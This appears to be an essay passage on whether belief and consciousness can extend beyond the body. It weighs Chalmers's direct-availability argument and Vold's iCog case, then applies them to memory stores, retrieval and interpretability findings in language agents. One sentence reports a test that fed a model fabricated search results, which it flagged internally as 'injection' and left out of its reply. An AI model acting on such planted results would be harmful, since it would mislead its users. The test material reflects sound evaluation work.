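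Tetris is a poor example for Vold's purpose. The computer rotates a shape faster than a player can mentally, so the screen is fast enough for the job. Someone who thinks that only standing states extend can also ignore her complaint. Still, anyone who uses speed to separate conscious from unconscious states has to show that the two need different speeds, and Vold finds no decisive evidence that they do.

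Chalmers later wrote that he was inclined to agree with Vold about bandwidth, because of the case of vision. Far more information travels from objects to the eye than leaves the eye, and the amount falls again once the signals reach the brain. If bandwidth were what mattered, the path from an object to the eye would be a better candidate for the basis of experience than any later stage in the eye or brain.

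Chalmers rejects an attempt to save the original suggestion by appealing to attention. People can attend to only a little of what their eyes take in, but he replies that attention also limits how much we can do with information that is already in the brain. If some of that information gives rise to experience without attention, he says, it is hard to see why information from the senses couldn't do the same.

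### One step or two

Chalmers kept the other half of his suggestion. What consciousness needs, he now thinks, is relatively *direct* access to information, however much or little there is of it. We can set out his argument like this:

1. A state is conscious only if the information it carries is directly available for global control, which means for guiding reasoning, speech and action in general.
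2. When a person reaches information through perception and action, that information is available for global control only indirectly.
3. So no state that extends through perception and action is conscious.

The first premise comes from Chalmers's earlier work on the neural basis of consciousness. People can usually talk about, point to or otherwise act on what they are conscious of, and information they can use this freely is generally conscious. Chalmers points out that Michael Tye defended a similar requirement in 1995, when he wrote that conscious states must be "poised" to control reasoning and action.

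To support the second premise, Chalmers argues that the words in a notebook can guide what Otto does only after signals travel from the page to his eye, then to his visual cortex, and then to the parts of the brain that control reasoning and action. The neural activity behind an experience is already somewhere between the visual cortex and those control systems.

This would explain why nobody can find a suitable Olga and Twin Olga in everyday life. If the women match from the skin inward, the last stretch carries the same signals in both of them. Any difference between their surroundings has not yet reached their senses, and once it does, they no longer match.

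Belief seems to need less direct access. According to Chalmers, a standing belief plausibly has to be available to consciousness, and through consciousness it is available for controlling behavior. Inga's memory of the address can become a conscious thought, which can then guide her walk. Chalmers calls this a two-step sort of availability, and Otto's notebook entry has it too. He reads the entry, becomes conscious of the address, and walks to 53rd Street. Otto has to use his eyes to become conscious of the address and Inga doesn't, but if the extended mind thesis is correct, this doesn't affect whether he has the belief.

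An experience is already conscious, so it can't be available in two steps, the first of which is becoming conscious. That leaves only the step from consciousness to control, and Chalmers thinks it plausible that this step can't involve perception. So Otto's belief can extend into his notebook, but his experience can't. This contrast between belief and experience doesn't depend on any view about notebooks, since everyone who accepts standing beliefs agrees that Inga could have hers in dreamless sleep, when she isn't experiencing anything.

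Chalmers's foreword gives another reason to expect belief to be more flexible. It is natural to say that Otto walked north because he believed the museum was on 53rd Street, and just as natural to say that he reached for his notebook because he *didn't* know where the museum was. Chalmers compares this to the Necker cube, a line drawing that flips between two orientations as one looks at it. He also gives an example without a notebook, in which a woman thinks for a moment before she says that 7 times 8 is 56. We may say that she didn't know the answer when we are explaining why she hesitated, but that she did when we are explaining why she got every question right.

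Pain seems different from belief, because whether Otto's toe hurts doesn't depend on which of his actions we are trying to explain. If what he believes depends partly on what we want to explain, and what he experiences doesn't, it wouldn't be surprising if a notebook could hold his beliefs but not his experiences.

The account of belief has a weak point, however. Inga's memory can guide her around the right corner while she thinks about paintings, without first becoming a conscious thought. Otto's entry can't influence where he walks while the notebook is shut. If a standing belief must be able to guide action without conscious recall, the entry isn't one. Chalmers could answer that many ordinary beliefs never do this. Someone who remembers a primary school teacher's name may only ever use it by consciously recalling it, and we still say she believes that was the teacher's name.

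### A piece of brain behind the ear

Vold also argues directly for extended consciousness by adapting the argument about Otto. She says that something is part of a conscious state because of the role it plays. Something outside the body could play the same role as a part of the brain that everyone counts as part of a conscious state. If so, a conscious state can be partly outside the body.

Vold's example is a device she calls the iCog. A patient's brain is deteriorating, and her doctors have silicon chips that can do the work of the failing neurons. They decide it is safer to leave the chips outside her skull, so they put them in a small device that sits in her ear like a hearing aid, and connect it by wire to her healthy neurons. If the chips do everything the failing neurons did, Vold sees no reason why their location should matter to the patient's experiences.

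Vold offers a second version for critics who might object that silicon could never be fast enough, or could never support experience at all. In this version, the device contains living neurons, and a long axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's signals, connects them to the rest of the brain. The whole basis of the patient's experience is then made of neurons, and only its location is unusual. Vold points out in her thesis that even philosophers who think pain is nothing more than a certain kind of activity in neurons can accept this version, because it has the right kind of activity.

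Chalmers could have disputed the claim that playing the right role is enough to make something part of a conscious state, since he finds functionalism about consciousness implausible. Vold thinks he would then have to explain why he accepts the parity principle. In the foreword, Chalmers says that the principle requires only a very weak functionalism. If something plays the same role as a mental state, we should presume that it is one, unless someone can point to a relevant difference other than location. For an experience, the lack of direct availability could be such a difference.

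Chalmers accepts that an experience could extend into the iCog, which is much like the module on a belt that he had imagined himself. He replies that the iCog is an extended circuit, like Diva's, and exchanges signals with the rest of the brain without going through the senses, so it may give the control systems direct access to information. He thinks the interesting question is whether minds extend through perception and action, and the iCog isn't an example of that.

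In her thesis, Vold considers the related objection that an iCog would only make the brain bigger. She answers that a USB key adds to a computer's hardware, but nobody says it is inside the computer. She also quotes Clark and Chalmers, who proposed the extended mind thesis in 1998. They imagined people plugging a short-term memory module into their brains, and said the processes involving it would be as cognitive as if they had been there all along. Commenting on an earlier draft, Aizawa asked why imagining an iCog should teach us any more than imagining someone whose skullcap a surgeon has removed.

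Vold and Chalmers disagree here about little except which thesis should be called "extended consciousness." Both think that part of the basis of an experience could be outside the skull, behind someone's ear. That counts against the view that the skull itself is what matters, but it doesn't settle whether consciousness can extend into notebooks and phones, because their owners have to look at them.

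The same limit also affects Vold's argument against Gertler. Gertler avoids the conclusion that the mind extends by saying that only conscious states are mental in the full sense. Vold argues that this response fails if conscious states can extend too. But Gertler could accept the iCog as part of the mind, narrowly defined, and still exclude everything written on paper. To challenge that exclusion, Vold would need an experience that extends into something more like Otto's notebook.

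### What "direct" could mean

Glasses are more like the notebook than the iCog is, because they work through the eyes. Vold is tentatively willing to accept that perception and action are the boundaries of the mind, but she argues that these boundaries can move. Someone who wears glasses perceives through the lenses as well as through her eyes, so the lenses belong to her perceptual system, just as someone could come to feel and act through a transplanted or bionic hand.

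Chalmers grants that glasses may give a person as direct access to her surroundings as her eyes do. But eyes and glasses both deal with information that is still in the environment, so he says we should instead compare how the brain's control systems get information from elsewhere in the brain with how they get it from the environment. Only information from the environment has to come through perception.

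If Chalmers is right, Olga's retinas fail his requirement along with her glasses, because information in the retinas still has to travel to the visual cortex and beyond. His requirement therefore doesn't just assume that consciousness stays inside the skull, since it excludes some things in the head and admits some outside it, such as the iCog.

It is harder to defend Chalmers against the charge that his argument assumes something about perception that his opponents reject. If "directly available" means "available without first passing through perception", the second premise is true by definition, and the first amounts to the claim that nothing we have to perceive can be part of an experience. Noë and other enactivists deny this claim, so the argument gives them no reason to change their minds. Vold complained in her thesis that it is "not entirely clear" what "direct" means in Chalmers's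 original suggestion. *On The Possibility of Extended Consciousness*, an article in Turkish, makes a similar complaint about his later argument and adds that Chalmers accepts that nobody has yet determined sufficient conditions for directness.

The evidence for the first premise doesn't settle which meaning to choose. People can generally report straight away what they are conscious of, whether it is a headache or a mug on the desk. An enactivist can say that the mug's colour is available straight away because the mug is there and the person is looking at it.

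If we defined directness by the number of steps between information and control, we would have to say how many steps are too many. Chalmers says only that consciousness needs *relatively* direct access, and even the last stretch of his route involves many neurons, one after another. We would also have to say where the control systems are, which may be harder in some animals than in others. Vold's *Can Consciousness Extend?* (2020) mentions octopuses, whose nervous systems are distributed. If control is distributed too, the same information could be close to one control system and far from another.

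Passing through a sense organ may not be what matters either. Clark imagined a version of Diva's device that reached her brain through her senses. Suppose the iCog also did this, by sending its signals as flashes of light into one eye, too faint for the patient to notice. If her brain could use these signals exactly as it used the wired ones, it would be odd if her experience no longer extended into the device merely because the signals now passed through her eye. Chalmers recognizes that there are borderline cases. He says that unconscious perception is at least a move towards the way an extended circuit works, though he would still count minds that extended through it as supporting his thesis.

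His contrast between one step and two suggests a better definition: information is directly available if it can reach the control systems without first entering consciousness. This definition doesn't involve the skull or the senses. The entry in Otto's shut notebook isn't directly available, because it can guide him only once he has consciously read it. The definition also makes the first premise hard to deny, because if information still has to enter consciousness before it can guide what someone says and does, that person isn't conscious of it yet.

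With this definition, the second premise no longer covers everything that people perceive. A driver responds to small changes in the road that never enter her consciousness. Chalmers could reply that this information controls only her steering and isn't available for control in general, since she can't report it or reason from it. He has a weaker reply to an enactivist, who thinks that ordinary seeing has only one step. For the enactivist, seeing a mug on the desk is already an experience that includes the mug, and the perceiver doesn't have to fetch that experience from it. So the definition gives us a good reason to treat Otto's belief and his experience differently in the case of the notebook, but no reason to exclude the mug from the experience of seeing it.

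### Access or experience

Chalmers's first premise ties consciousness to direct availability for global control, which is very close to what Block calls access consciousness. If the premise is about access consciousness, it is true almost by definition, but then the conclusion is only that no access-conscious state extends through perception and action. Someone could accept this and still think that experiences extend. To support the split view, Chalmers needs the premise to be true of phenomenal consciousness.

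The first premise is then a much bolder claim. Block's pneumatic drill may be a counterexample, since he thinks the woman experienced the noise for some time before she had access to it. Chalmers can reply that he requires only that information be *available*, and she could have noticed the drill at any moment. But Otto can also turn his attention at any moment to a notebook lying open in front of him. To explain why the noise is part of the woman's experience and the page isn't part of Otto's, Chalmers would have to say that the noise has already reached her brain. That again relies on the difference between direct and indirect availability, so this defence of the first premise depends on his account of directness.

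Another difficulty is that the evidence linking experience to availability comes from experiences that people can report, so it would leave out any that weren't available for report. Chalmers originally proposed the link as an assumption for scientists to adopt before looking for the neural basis of consciousness, so their experiments can't confirm it independently. And since he rejects functionalism about consciousness, he can't say that availability makes a state an experience. He can say that the two go together in every known case, but all of those cases involve people with ordinary brains and no iCogs, so they are a narrow basis for a claim about what consciousness requires.

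Chalmers doesn't regard his argument as conclusive. He says that believers in extended consciousness can deny that consciousness needs direct availability, or argue that some extended processes have the right kind. He offers the argument as an explanation for people who know of no plausible cases of experience extending through perception and action, and who therefore already doubt that it does. It is most useful to those who have found no convincing pair like Olga and Twin Olga, because it can help explain why. It is much less useful to an enactivist, who can say that matching two women from the skin inward isn't a fair way to look for an experience that consists in interacting with the world.

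## Stored and retrieved entries in a language agent's memory

Otto's notebook can guide him only after he reads it, and some AI systems depend on written notes in much the same way. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In a language agent, such a model repeatedly reads input, reasons and acts, for example by checking a calendar or sending an email. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe a language agent as a model plus a harness, the ordinary code that assembles the model's input, runs the tools it calls and keeps track of the task. We can follow a piece of information through this system without deciding whether it experiences anything.

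### Where an agent keeps information

Some of an agent's information is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any text. A model can complete "the capital of France is" from its weights alone. Conversations normally don't change the weights, so the weights contain nothing about what a user said on Monday.

The context window is the text the model can process at a given step, including its instructions, the latest messages and the results of recent searches. Its size is limited, so older text drops out.

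Anything the agent needs for longer goes into an external store, which consists of files or a database outside the context window. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, compare this to Donald Norman's example of a shopping list. The list lets a shopper recognise what she needs instead of recalling it, though it doesn't improve her memory. Similarly, the model doesn't have to produce a fact from its weights if the harness can find the fact and show it to the model.

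### One note at five moments

Suppose a user tells her agent on Monday that a client has restricted hours, and the agent saves the note "the client meets only after 15:00". By Thursday, Monday's conversation has dropped out of the context, and nobody has mentioned the client since. The note is dispositionally available, because the agent could find and use it if it became relevant. If the harness gave the model no way to search the store, the same words would be as useless as a notebook Otto had left at home.

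On Thursday the user asks for an email proposing a meeting. The model writes a search query, such as "client meeting times", and the search software compares it with every entry in the store. The software typically turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and ranks the entries by how close their embeddings are to the query's. The software has now processed the note about the client's hours, but the model hasn't received any of it. The query is about those hours but doesn't contain them, just as Otto can think that he should look up an address without thinking of 53rd Street. Although the search is an active process, the note is still only dispositionally available to the agent's reasoning, and it will stay that way if the software returns only higher-ranked entries.

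If the note ranks high enough, the harness copies it into the context. The stored entry stays where it was and is still only available. The copy is in the text that the model processes next, and whether that is enough for occurrent access depends on which test we use. Suppose a colleague then changes the stored entry to 13:00 because the client's hours have changed. The copy still has the old time, so the agent will use 15:00 in the email. If the stored entry is what the agent believes, the agent is acting on a different time from the one it believes.

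The model then writes the email one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it reaches the proposed time, it writes 15:30. If it does so because of the note, the agent is occurrently accessing the copy at that point. We could check by changing the copy to "only before 11:00" and running the step again. If the time in the email changed, that would be good evidence that the model was using the note. If it didn't, the model might still have been using the note, since the user may also have mentioned the afternoon in her request. By the time the model writes "Kind regards", it has probably stopped using the note, though the copy is still in the context, just as Otto's notebook may still be open when he looks up to watch the traffic.

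Later, the harness removes the copy to make room for other text. The stored entry is dispositionally available, as it was before the search. The email includes the time, 15:30, but not the reason for it. If the user asks whether 10:00 would work instead, the agent has to search again.

### Three tests for occurrent access

It is harder to settle whether the agent accesses the copy while it is in the context window. On a *context test*, the agent accesses any information in the context window. On a *use test*, it accesses information only when the current step uses it. On a *workspace test*, it accesses information only when that information is among the few contents that the model can report and reason with flexibly at that moment.

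The context test is the easiest to apply, since anyone with the agent's logs can see what was in the context. But Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, cite a 2024 finding by Liu and colleagues that models reliably miss facts in the middle of long contexts. Newer models may do this less often, but even one missed fact shows that a model can have a fact in its context without using it.

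More recent evidence comes from inside the models. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. Such a model processes text in layers. At each layer, and for each token, it has a long list of numbers, called a vector, which later layers read and change. The researchers wanted to find the parts of these vectors that dispose the model to say particular words. They measured how a tiny change to a vector would affect the model's final vectors for that token and all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

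J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], where t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ for token t, and E is the average. The researchers multiply a vector by J_ℓ, then apply the operations the model normally uses to turn its final vector into words. The result is a ranked list of the words that the vector tends to make the model say, now or later. They call this tool the Jacobian lens. The J-space is their name for the vectors that combine a small number of these word directions, usually at most 25.

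They also found that the model reasons with what is in the J-space. In one example, they asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", a word that was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across fifty questions of this kind, these swaps produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of trials. They compare the J-space to the global workspace that Baars proposed for the brain, and take no position on whether the model experiences anything.

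Very little of the context is in this workspace at any moment. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of eighty unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared in the workspace at each comma, and only one or two at any single layer. With a list of animals, almost all eighty names appeared after the model had read the first few, including names it hadn't reached yet. It seems to have represented the category rather than recalled each item. A note about a client's hours, early in a long context about something else, could easily be missing from the workspace.

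The model can still recover the words, because a mechanism called attention lets it fetch what it computed for any earlier token. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to theories on which human working memory holds some items in temporary changes to the connections between neurons, with no continuing activity, until a cue revives them. In a response that opens Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache say that all past tokens, even distant ones, are equally available to attention. If so, the model can reach the fact in the middle of a long context but may still fail to fetch it. The copy of the note is therefore better described as readily available than as accessed, at least until some step draws on it.

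The use test and the workspace test can also give different results, because a model can use information that isn't in its workspace. To continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, a model has to track how many characters it has written. Sonnet 4.5 broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed nothing. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

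A language model can also have information in its workspace that its current task doesn't use. While Sonnet 4.5 continued a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-space, but replacing it with "French" didn't stop the model from writing Spanish. When the model was instead asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the same replacement changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo.

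The use test seems best for deciding whether access is occurrent, because an occurrent state only has to be active. The model's count of characters is active in the way that an expert driver's small corrections are, whether or not the model can report it. The workspace test is closer to Block's broadcast definition of access consciousness. The vectors that the lens picks out are active at the time, although it picks them out by what they *dispose* the model to say, which may recall the trouble with the word "poised". An unread note also disposes the agent to say "after 15:00" if someone asks, but the model's current activity doesn't carry that information.

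The workspace test would be hard to apply to this note anyway. The lens has one direction per token, and "15:00" is probably several tokens. It also shows which concepts are active but not how they relate. If it showed "client" and "afternoon", we couldn't tell whether the client or the user avoided mornings. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge both limits. In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long find strong evidence that some of the model's representations are specially accessible, but they aren't yet convinced that these form a single workspace. Different mechanisms might make different representations accessible.

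How the agent uses the note may also matter. When the researchers suppressed the strongest contents of the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 could still copy answers out of a passage about as well as before, but it failed at almost all questions that needed two steps of reasoning. If the user simply asks when the client can meet, the agent may be able to copy the answer from the note without the workspace. To choose between three free slots in the user's calendar, it has to work out which ones the note rules out, and this is more likely to involve the workspace. The agent could also write down that 9:00 and 11:00 are too early, and the step that writes the email may then draw on that sentence instead of the note. Suppressing the J-space did less harm on mathematics problems when the model wrote out its working, presumably because later steps could read the earlier results in the text.

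### Five facts and a single read

Khan and Lipizzi tested what happens when a fact is in an agent's store but may not reach its context. In a six-turn trip-planning conversation, a user stated five constraints, such as being vegetarian, and later asked the agent to list them. The harness showed the model only the last four messages, so by then the constraints were no longer in its context. Khan and Lipizzi ran gpt-5-nano, gpt-5-mini, gpt-5 and gpt-5.5 five times each in every condition.

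Without memory tools, the models recalled none of the five constraints in any run, even when warned that earlier messages would disappear. But when instructed to restate every constraint at the end of each reply, they recalled all five every time. In another twenty runs, the models had one tool for saving facts to a store and one for searching it, and they recalled an average of 3.6 to 4.8 constraints, depending on the model.

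The store kept all 244 entries that the agents wrote over the twenty runs, so it didn't cause the misses. Each agent searched only once, when the user asked for the list, and the search returned at most eight entries. Because the agents couldn't see what they had already saved, they often saved the same constraint again in different words, up to four times, and these duplicates took up some of the eight places. In every run, the reply contained exactly the constraints that the search had returned. Eight runs returned all five constraints, six returned four and six returned three.

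Khan and Lipizzi then had the harness check each new entry against the store and silently drop it if it was too similar to an existing one. The agent recalled all five constraints in eighteen of twenty fresh runs. In one of the other two, the agent never saved the user's constraint about heights. In the other, the check failed to match "Traveler is vegetarian" with "User is vegetarian", and the duplicates again helped crowd out a constraint.

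Whether an entry is available therefore depends partly on what else is in the store. A constraint can be stored word for word and still miss the top eight because the agent saved another constraint four times. An entry that this search didn't return is also different from one that no search would have returned. The agents might have found the missing constraints with a second search, so those constraints may still have been dispositionally available, though less reliably than the others.

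The perfect match between searches and replies is weaker evidence about what models do with text in their context, because the instructions told the agents to reproduce every item they recalled and the search results were short. A model that repeats eight lines on request may still overlook one line in a hundred pages. The task was also small. Khan, who develops the storage software used in the experiment, designed the window so that the models would fail without help. These limitations don't affect the main finding that the agents' replies depended on what they retrieved, not on everything they had saved.

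The experiment records which text went where, and the results would be the same whether or not the models experienced anything. Khan and Lipizzi describe their claim as "functional, not phenomenal". Asking the models wouldn't settle whether they have experiences either. When Gurnee and colleagues partly suppressed the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 described its own stream of consciousness in more detached, mechanical language. But its language changed in the same way when it described how a person felt on opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space seems to support talk about experience in general, so such talk is poor evidence that the model has experiences.

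### Whether the unread note is a standing belief

Clark and Chalmers wrote their four conditions for Otto, but we can apply them to the agent's note. The first requires the agent to consult its store routinely. The agents in the recall experiment searched only when the user asked for earlier information, as instructed. In a later repeat of the experiment, some runs of gpt-5-nano saved facts and never searched for them. An agent like this might write the email without looking for the note. A harness that searched the store before every email would give the agent a habit much more like Otto's.

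Otto can also retrieve his information easily. An agent can do this when it retrieves the right entry on the first attempt, which becomes less likely as duplicates accumulate in its memory. Khan and Lipizzi think speed matters too, and tested its effects separately.

Khan and Lipizzi say their agents failed the condition of automatic endorsement because they read the store so little. But endorsement concerns what an agent does with information after finding it, and these agents repeated every constraint they found. Their failure was that they didn't look often enough. Other agents may well fail to endorse what they find. When a tester gave the model Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection", and the model left the results out of its reply. An agent this suspicious of its own notes would be like an Otto who double-checks every entry.

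The agent also saved the note because it accepted what the user said, which resembles Otto's past endorsement of his notebook entries. We don't know whether the agent endorsed the note consciously, but Clark and Chalmers doubted that belief requires conscious endorsement.

A careful agent's note could therefore meet the conditions about as well as Otto's entry does, except perhaps for conscious endorsement. The note would also explain the agent's actions, such as proposing 15:30 because the client meets only after 15:00. Duplicates would weaken such explanations. If the agent has saved the note four times and corrects only one copy when the client's hours change, its next search may return both the old and new times.

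The argument about Otto, however, starts from Inga, who undoubtedly has beliefs. In an agent, the nearest thing to Inga's memory is a fact in the model's weights, such as the capital of France. If the model believes that Paris is the capital of France, the parity principle gives us some reason to say that the agent believes what is in its note. If nothing in the weights is a belief, the note can't be a belief just because it plays the same role.

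The problem is sharper on Chalmers's two-step account of standing belief, which requires that a belief be available to consciousness. He proposed the account for people, and applying it to language agents goes beyond what he claims in that argument. If an agent has no experiences, its note can't be available to consciousness, so on a literal reading the note isn't a standing belief. But neither is anything in the model's weights. The requirement is therefore a reason to doubt that such an agent has beliefs at all, not a reason to count what is in the weights and exclude what is in the store.

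We could instead replace consciousness in the requirement with access consciousness in Block's sense. The note would then be available first to something like a workspace, and from there to the control of what the agent writes. This keeps the structure of Chalmers's account, and researchers can partly test whether a given agent meets the revised requirement.

Chalmers might not accept the change. He rejects functionalism about consciousness, and he holds that memories get their content from their relations to conscious states. An agent without conscious states couldn't give content to its note this way. The note would be about the client only because people use those words to talk about clients, much like a sign on an office door.

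Someone who counts a state as a belief because of what it explains has less reason to worry about this. For them, the adapted requirement is enough, and a careful agent's note is a standing belief, or close enough to one that the difference won't affect our predictions of what the agent will do.

It is less clear what they should say about the constraints that Khan and Lipizzi's agents saved but didn't find. The user asked for those facts, and the agents answered without them. But people also fail to recall things they believe. If a woman can't think of a colleague's name, we still say she knows it, provided she would probably recall it on another try. The agents searched only once, so we don't know whether another search would have worked.

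## Where the agent ends, and whether faster memory changes the answer

Whether the note about the client's hours is outside the agent depends on what we count as the agent. If we count only the language model, the store is external to it, as Otto's notebook is to Otto. If we also count the harness, the store is part of the agent, and the note is as internal as Inga's memory of 53rd Street.

### The model or the whole system

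*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) draws the boundary around the model. It defines external memory as anything that stores knowledge outside the model's parameters or state, so a file is external even if it is on the same computer as the model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, draw a wider boundary, describing a language agent as a model plus the software that decides which stored sentences the model receives and when. On their view, a stored sentence is a belief or a desire because of the role this software gives it, so the belief belongs to the whole agent.

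The wider boundary, which includes the agent's store, is more useful for explaining what an agent does over several days. Two agents may run on the same model, yet one may book a client for the afternoon while the other books a different client for the morning, because their stores differ. The narrower boundary is more useful for explaining a single step, because the model can't reason with a note it hasn't received. Either boundary is acceptable if an argument uses the same one throughout.

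Where we draw the agent's boundary affects whether the note could be an example of an extended mind. The whole system receives messages from its user and acts by sending emails, whereas the note comes from inside it. If the note is a belief of the whole system, it is an internal belief that happens to be in English, so it doesn't extend the system's mind. We would still have to ask whether the note plays the role of a belief, as we would about a Martian with a notebook-like mechanism in its head.

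But deciding whether the store is part of the agent doesn't settle whether the agent is accessing the note. Human long-term memory is in the head, yet nearly all of it is inactive at any moment. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention, Dehaene and colleagues list long-term memory among the systems that feed the brain's global workspace, so its contents are outside the workspace until something brings them in. If the store is part of the agent, an unread note is like a memory the agent isn't currently recalling.

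### Which part of an agent is the workspace

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if global workspace theory is correct about phenomenal consciousness, engineers could easily build language agents that have experiences. Their designs for these agents also help with the question of access. On their account of the theory, several modules working in parallel produce representations that compete to get through a bottleneck into the workspace. The workspace maintains and combines the winners, then broadcasts the results back to enough of the modules.

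Their example is the agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent has a *memory stream*, a text file that contains its observations, beliefs and plans. A language model scores each entry for importance. When the agent has to act, a retrieval function ranks the entries by importance, recency and relevance, and passes the highest-ranked ones to the model. The agent also reflects from time to time, using the model to draw general conclusions from recent entries and adding them to the stream.

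Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat the memory stream as the nearest thing these agents have to a workspace, because perception, planning and action all go through it. They don't think it is a real workspace. Everything the agent observes goes into the stream, so nothing has to compete for entry, and it isn't clear that the agent has separate modules. The retrieval function is a bottleneck, but it limits what comes *out* of the stream.

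Under Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's final definition, a representation is conscious only while the workspace of a conscious system is *manipulating* it. So even if the memory stream were a workspace, an entry about last week's breakfast wouldn't be conscious until the agent retrieved it or reflected on it. Their first description of the theory requires only that the representation be present in the workspace. On that description, if the agent had experiences at all, the breakfast entry would be conscious even while the agent was busy planning a party. They couldn't exclude the entry on the ground that the stream contains too much, because they deny that a workspace has to be small. They say that someone whose working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand would be conscious of vastly more.

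They then redesign the agent, replacing the single stream with a perception module, a belief module, and a module for desires and plans, all connected to a central workspace. A competition function periodically selects what may enter the workspace. In their example it selects fifty items: the ten most salient perceptions, and the forty beliefs, desires and plans with the best combined scores for importance, relevance and recency. An unread note about a client would be in the belief module, outside the workspace, much like one of Inga's standing beliefs. The agent would access the note in the full sense only if the function selected it and the workspace then used it.

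The note could still have effects without entering the workspace, because the belief module scores beliefs for importance and draws inferences from them while the other modules are running. Suppose it combines the note about the client's hours with a record that the client has moved abroad, and infers that mornings are now possible. The note passes the use test for occurrent access because it was active during that inference, but it fails the workspace test because it never reached the workspace. The same is true of the corrections an expert driver makes without noticing.

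Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest a refresh function, which drops items from the workspace when their scores fall too low. Without one, a note that entered the workspace on Monday could still be there on Thursday even if no process was using it. Being in the workspace would then be no better evidence of access than being in the context window.

One objection to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument is that psychologists developed global workspace theory to distinguish conscious from unconscious information within a person, so we may not be able to use it to determine which *systems* are conscious. They have some sympathy with this objection. It matters much less if we only want to know which of its entries an agent is accessing, because that question also concerns differences within one system.

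### Whether the workspace does any work

A programmer can call part of an agent its workspace, but the rest of the agent may not use what is in it. For example, all fifty winning items might reach the model, but it might ignore them and answer from its weights. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) introduces a way to test whether the agent uses the workspace's contents.

They start with a network in which one module stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the network needs both records, but a correct answer doesn't reveal how the network combined them. The first module may have sent the holder's name, which the second then looked up. Or the message may already have contained the location, and the second module only passed it on.

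He and Wu tell these apart by swapping a message between two inputs. In the first, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They run the network on the first input but replace the message about who has the football with the one from the second. If the message has no effect on the receiving module, the network still outputs "room". If the module merely passes on an answer contained in the message, the network outputs "kitchen". If the module combines the message with its own records, it looks up Bill and the network outputs "hospital", which is not the correct answer for either input.

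He and Wu's main model is small, with 6.9 million parameters, and its modules can communicate only through a workspace. Across four trained versions, swapping the message produced the combined answer in 97.2 per cent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 per cent when they left the message alone. In another design with a workspace, one module could also read all the records. Those models answered every test question correctly but hardly used the workspace. When He and Wu blocked everything the modules received from it, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct. Swapping the messages changed none of the answers.

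In another comparison, two models with the same architecture differed only in their training data. One passed on answers and the other combined information. So we couldn't tell from even a complete diagram of an agent whether it uses the entries in its workspace.

The main model also gives an example of internal information that makes almost no difference until it is retrieved. The receiving module had Bill's location in its own memory all along, but it normally retrieved Jeff's. After the swap, it retrieved Bill's instead. When He and Wu kept the swapped message but restored the module's original lookup, the original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.

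We could use the same method on the agent's note. Suppose the user is free at 11:00 and 16:00 and, according to the note, the client can meet only after 15:00, so the agent proposes 16:00. In a second run, the
client can meet only before noon and the user is free at 9:00 and 17:00, so the agent proposes 9:00. We then put the note from the second run into the first. If the agent still proposes 16:00, it is ignoring the note. If it proposes 11:00, it has combined the new note with the calendar from the first run. It would propose 9:00 only if the inserted note included that time, perhaps because some other component had already done the reasoning.

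Swapping the note for a different one would tell us more than deleting it, because an agent can often get the same information elsewhere. He and Wu trained two models with a second route between the modules. Swapping the workspace messages moved 76 and 134 outputs to the combined answer, so the models were using the workspace, even though they lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers when it was switched off.

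Most of this evidence comes from tiny models and artificial questions. He and Wu also tried the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained model, at a point where it had to look up a name in a table of codes. The combined answers rose from 12 to 71 of 128, which is a substantial effect, but 71 is only about 55 per cent of the total, far below 97 per cent. An agent working through a crowded inbox would also have many more routes to check.

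### Three ways to connect a store

Agents differ in how their notes reach the model. Chalmers holds that consciousness requires information to be directly available for global control, and that anything that arrives through perception is available only indirectly. He had people in mind, but we can also use his criterion to ask how directly a note reaches whatever controls an agent's reasoning and output, without assuming that the agent experiences anything.

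In many agents, the model requests a search and reads the result, which is the connection most like Otto's with his notebook. If the agent is the model, a stored note is only indirectly available, because the model has to act and then take in the note from outside before it can reason with it.

The comparison with perception is weak, though, because the model has no separate sense organs. It receives the user's messages, the search results and its own earlier reasoning as text in the same context window. If reading text there counts as perception, the model perceives its own reasoning every time it continues a thought. Chalmers can say where Otto's perception stops because Otto sees his notebook but not his thoughts, whereas that boundary is hard to find in a language model.

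Alternatively, the software can insert entries into the context before the model begins a step, without a query from the model. The model may have no information about what else is in the store. Chalmers's version of the extended mind thesis requires perception *and* action, and here the model takes no action to get the entry. The case is more like a memory that comes to mind unprompted, or the text that appears in the Terminator's field of view. This is ordinary internal recall if the agent is the whole system, but if the agent is the model, the entry still arrives as text from outside.

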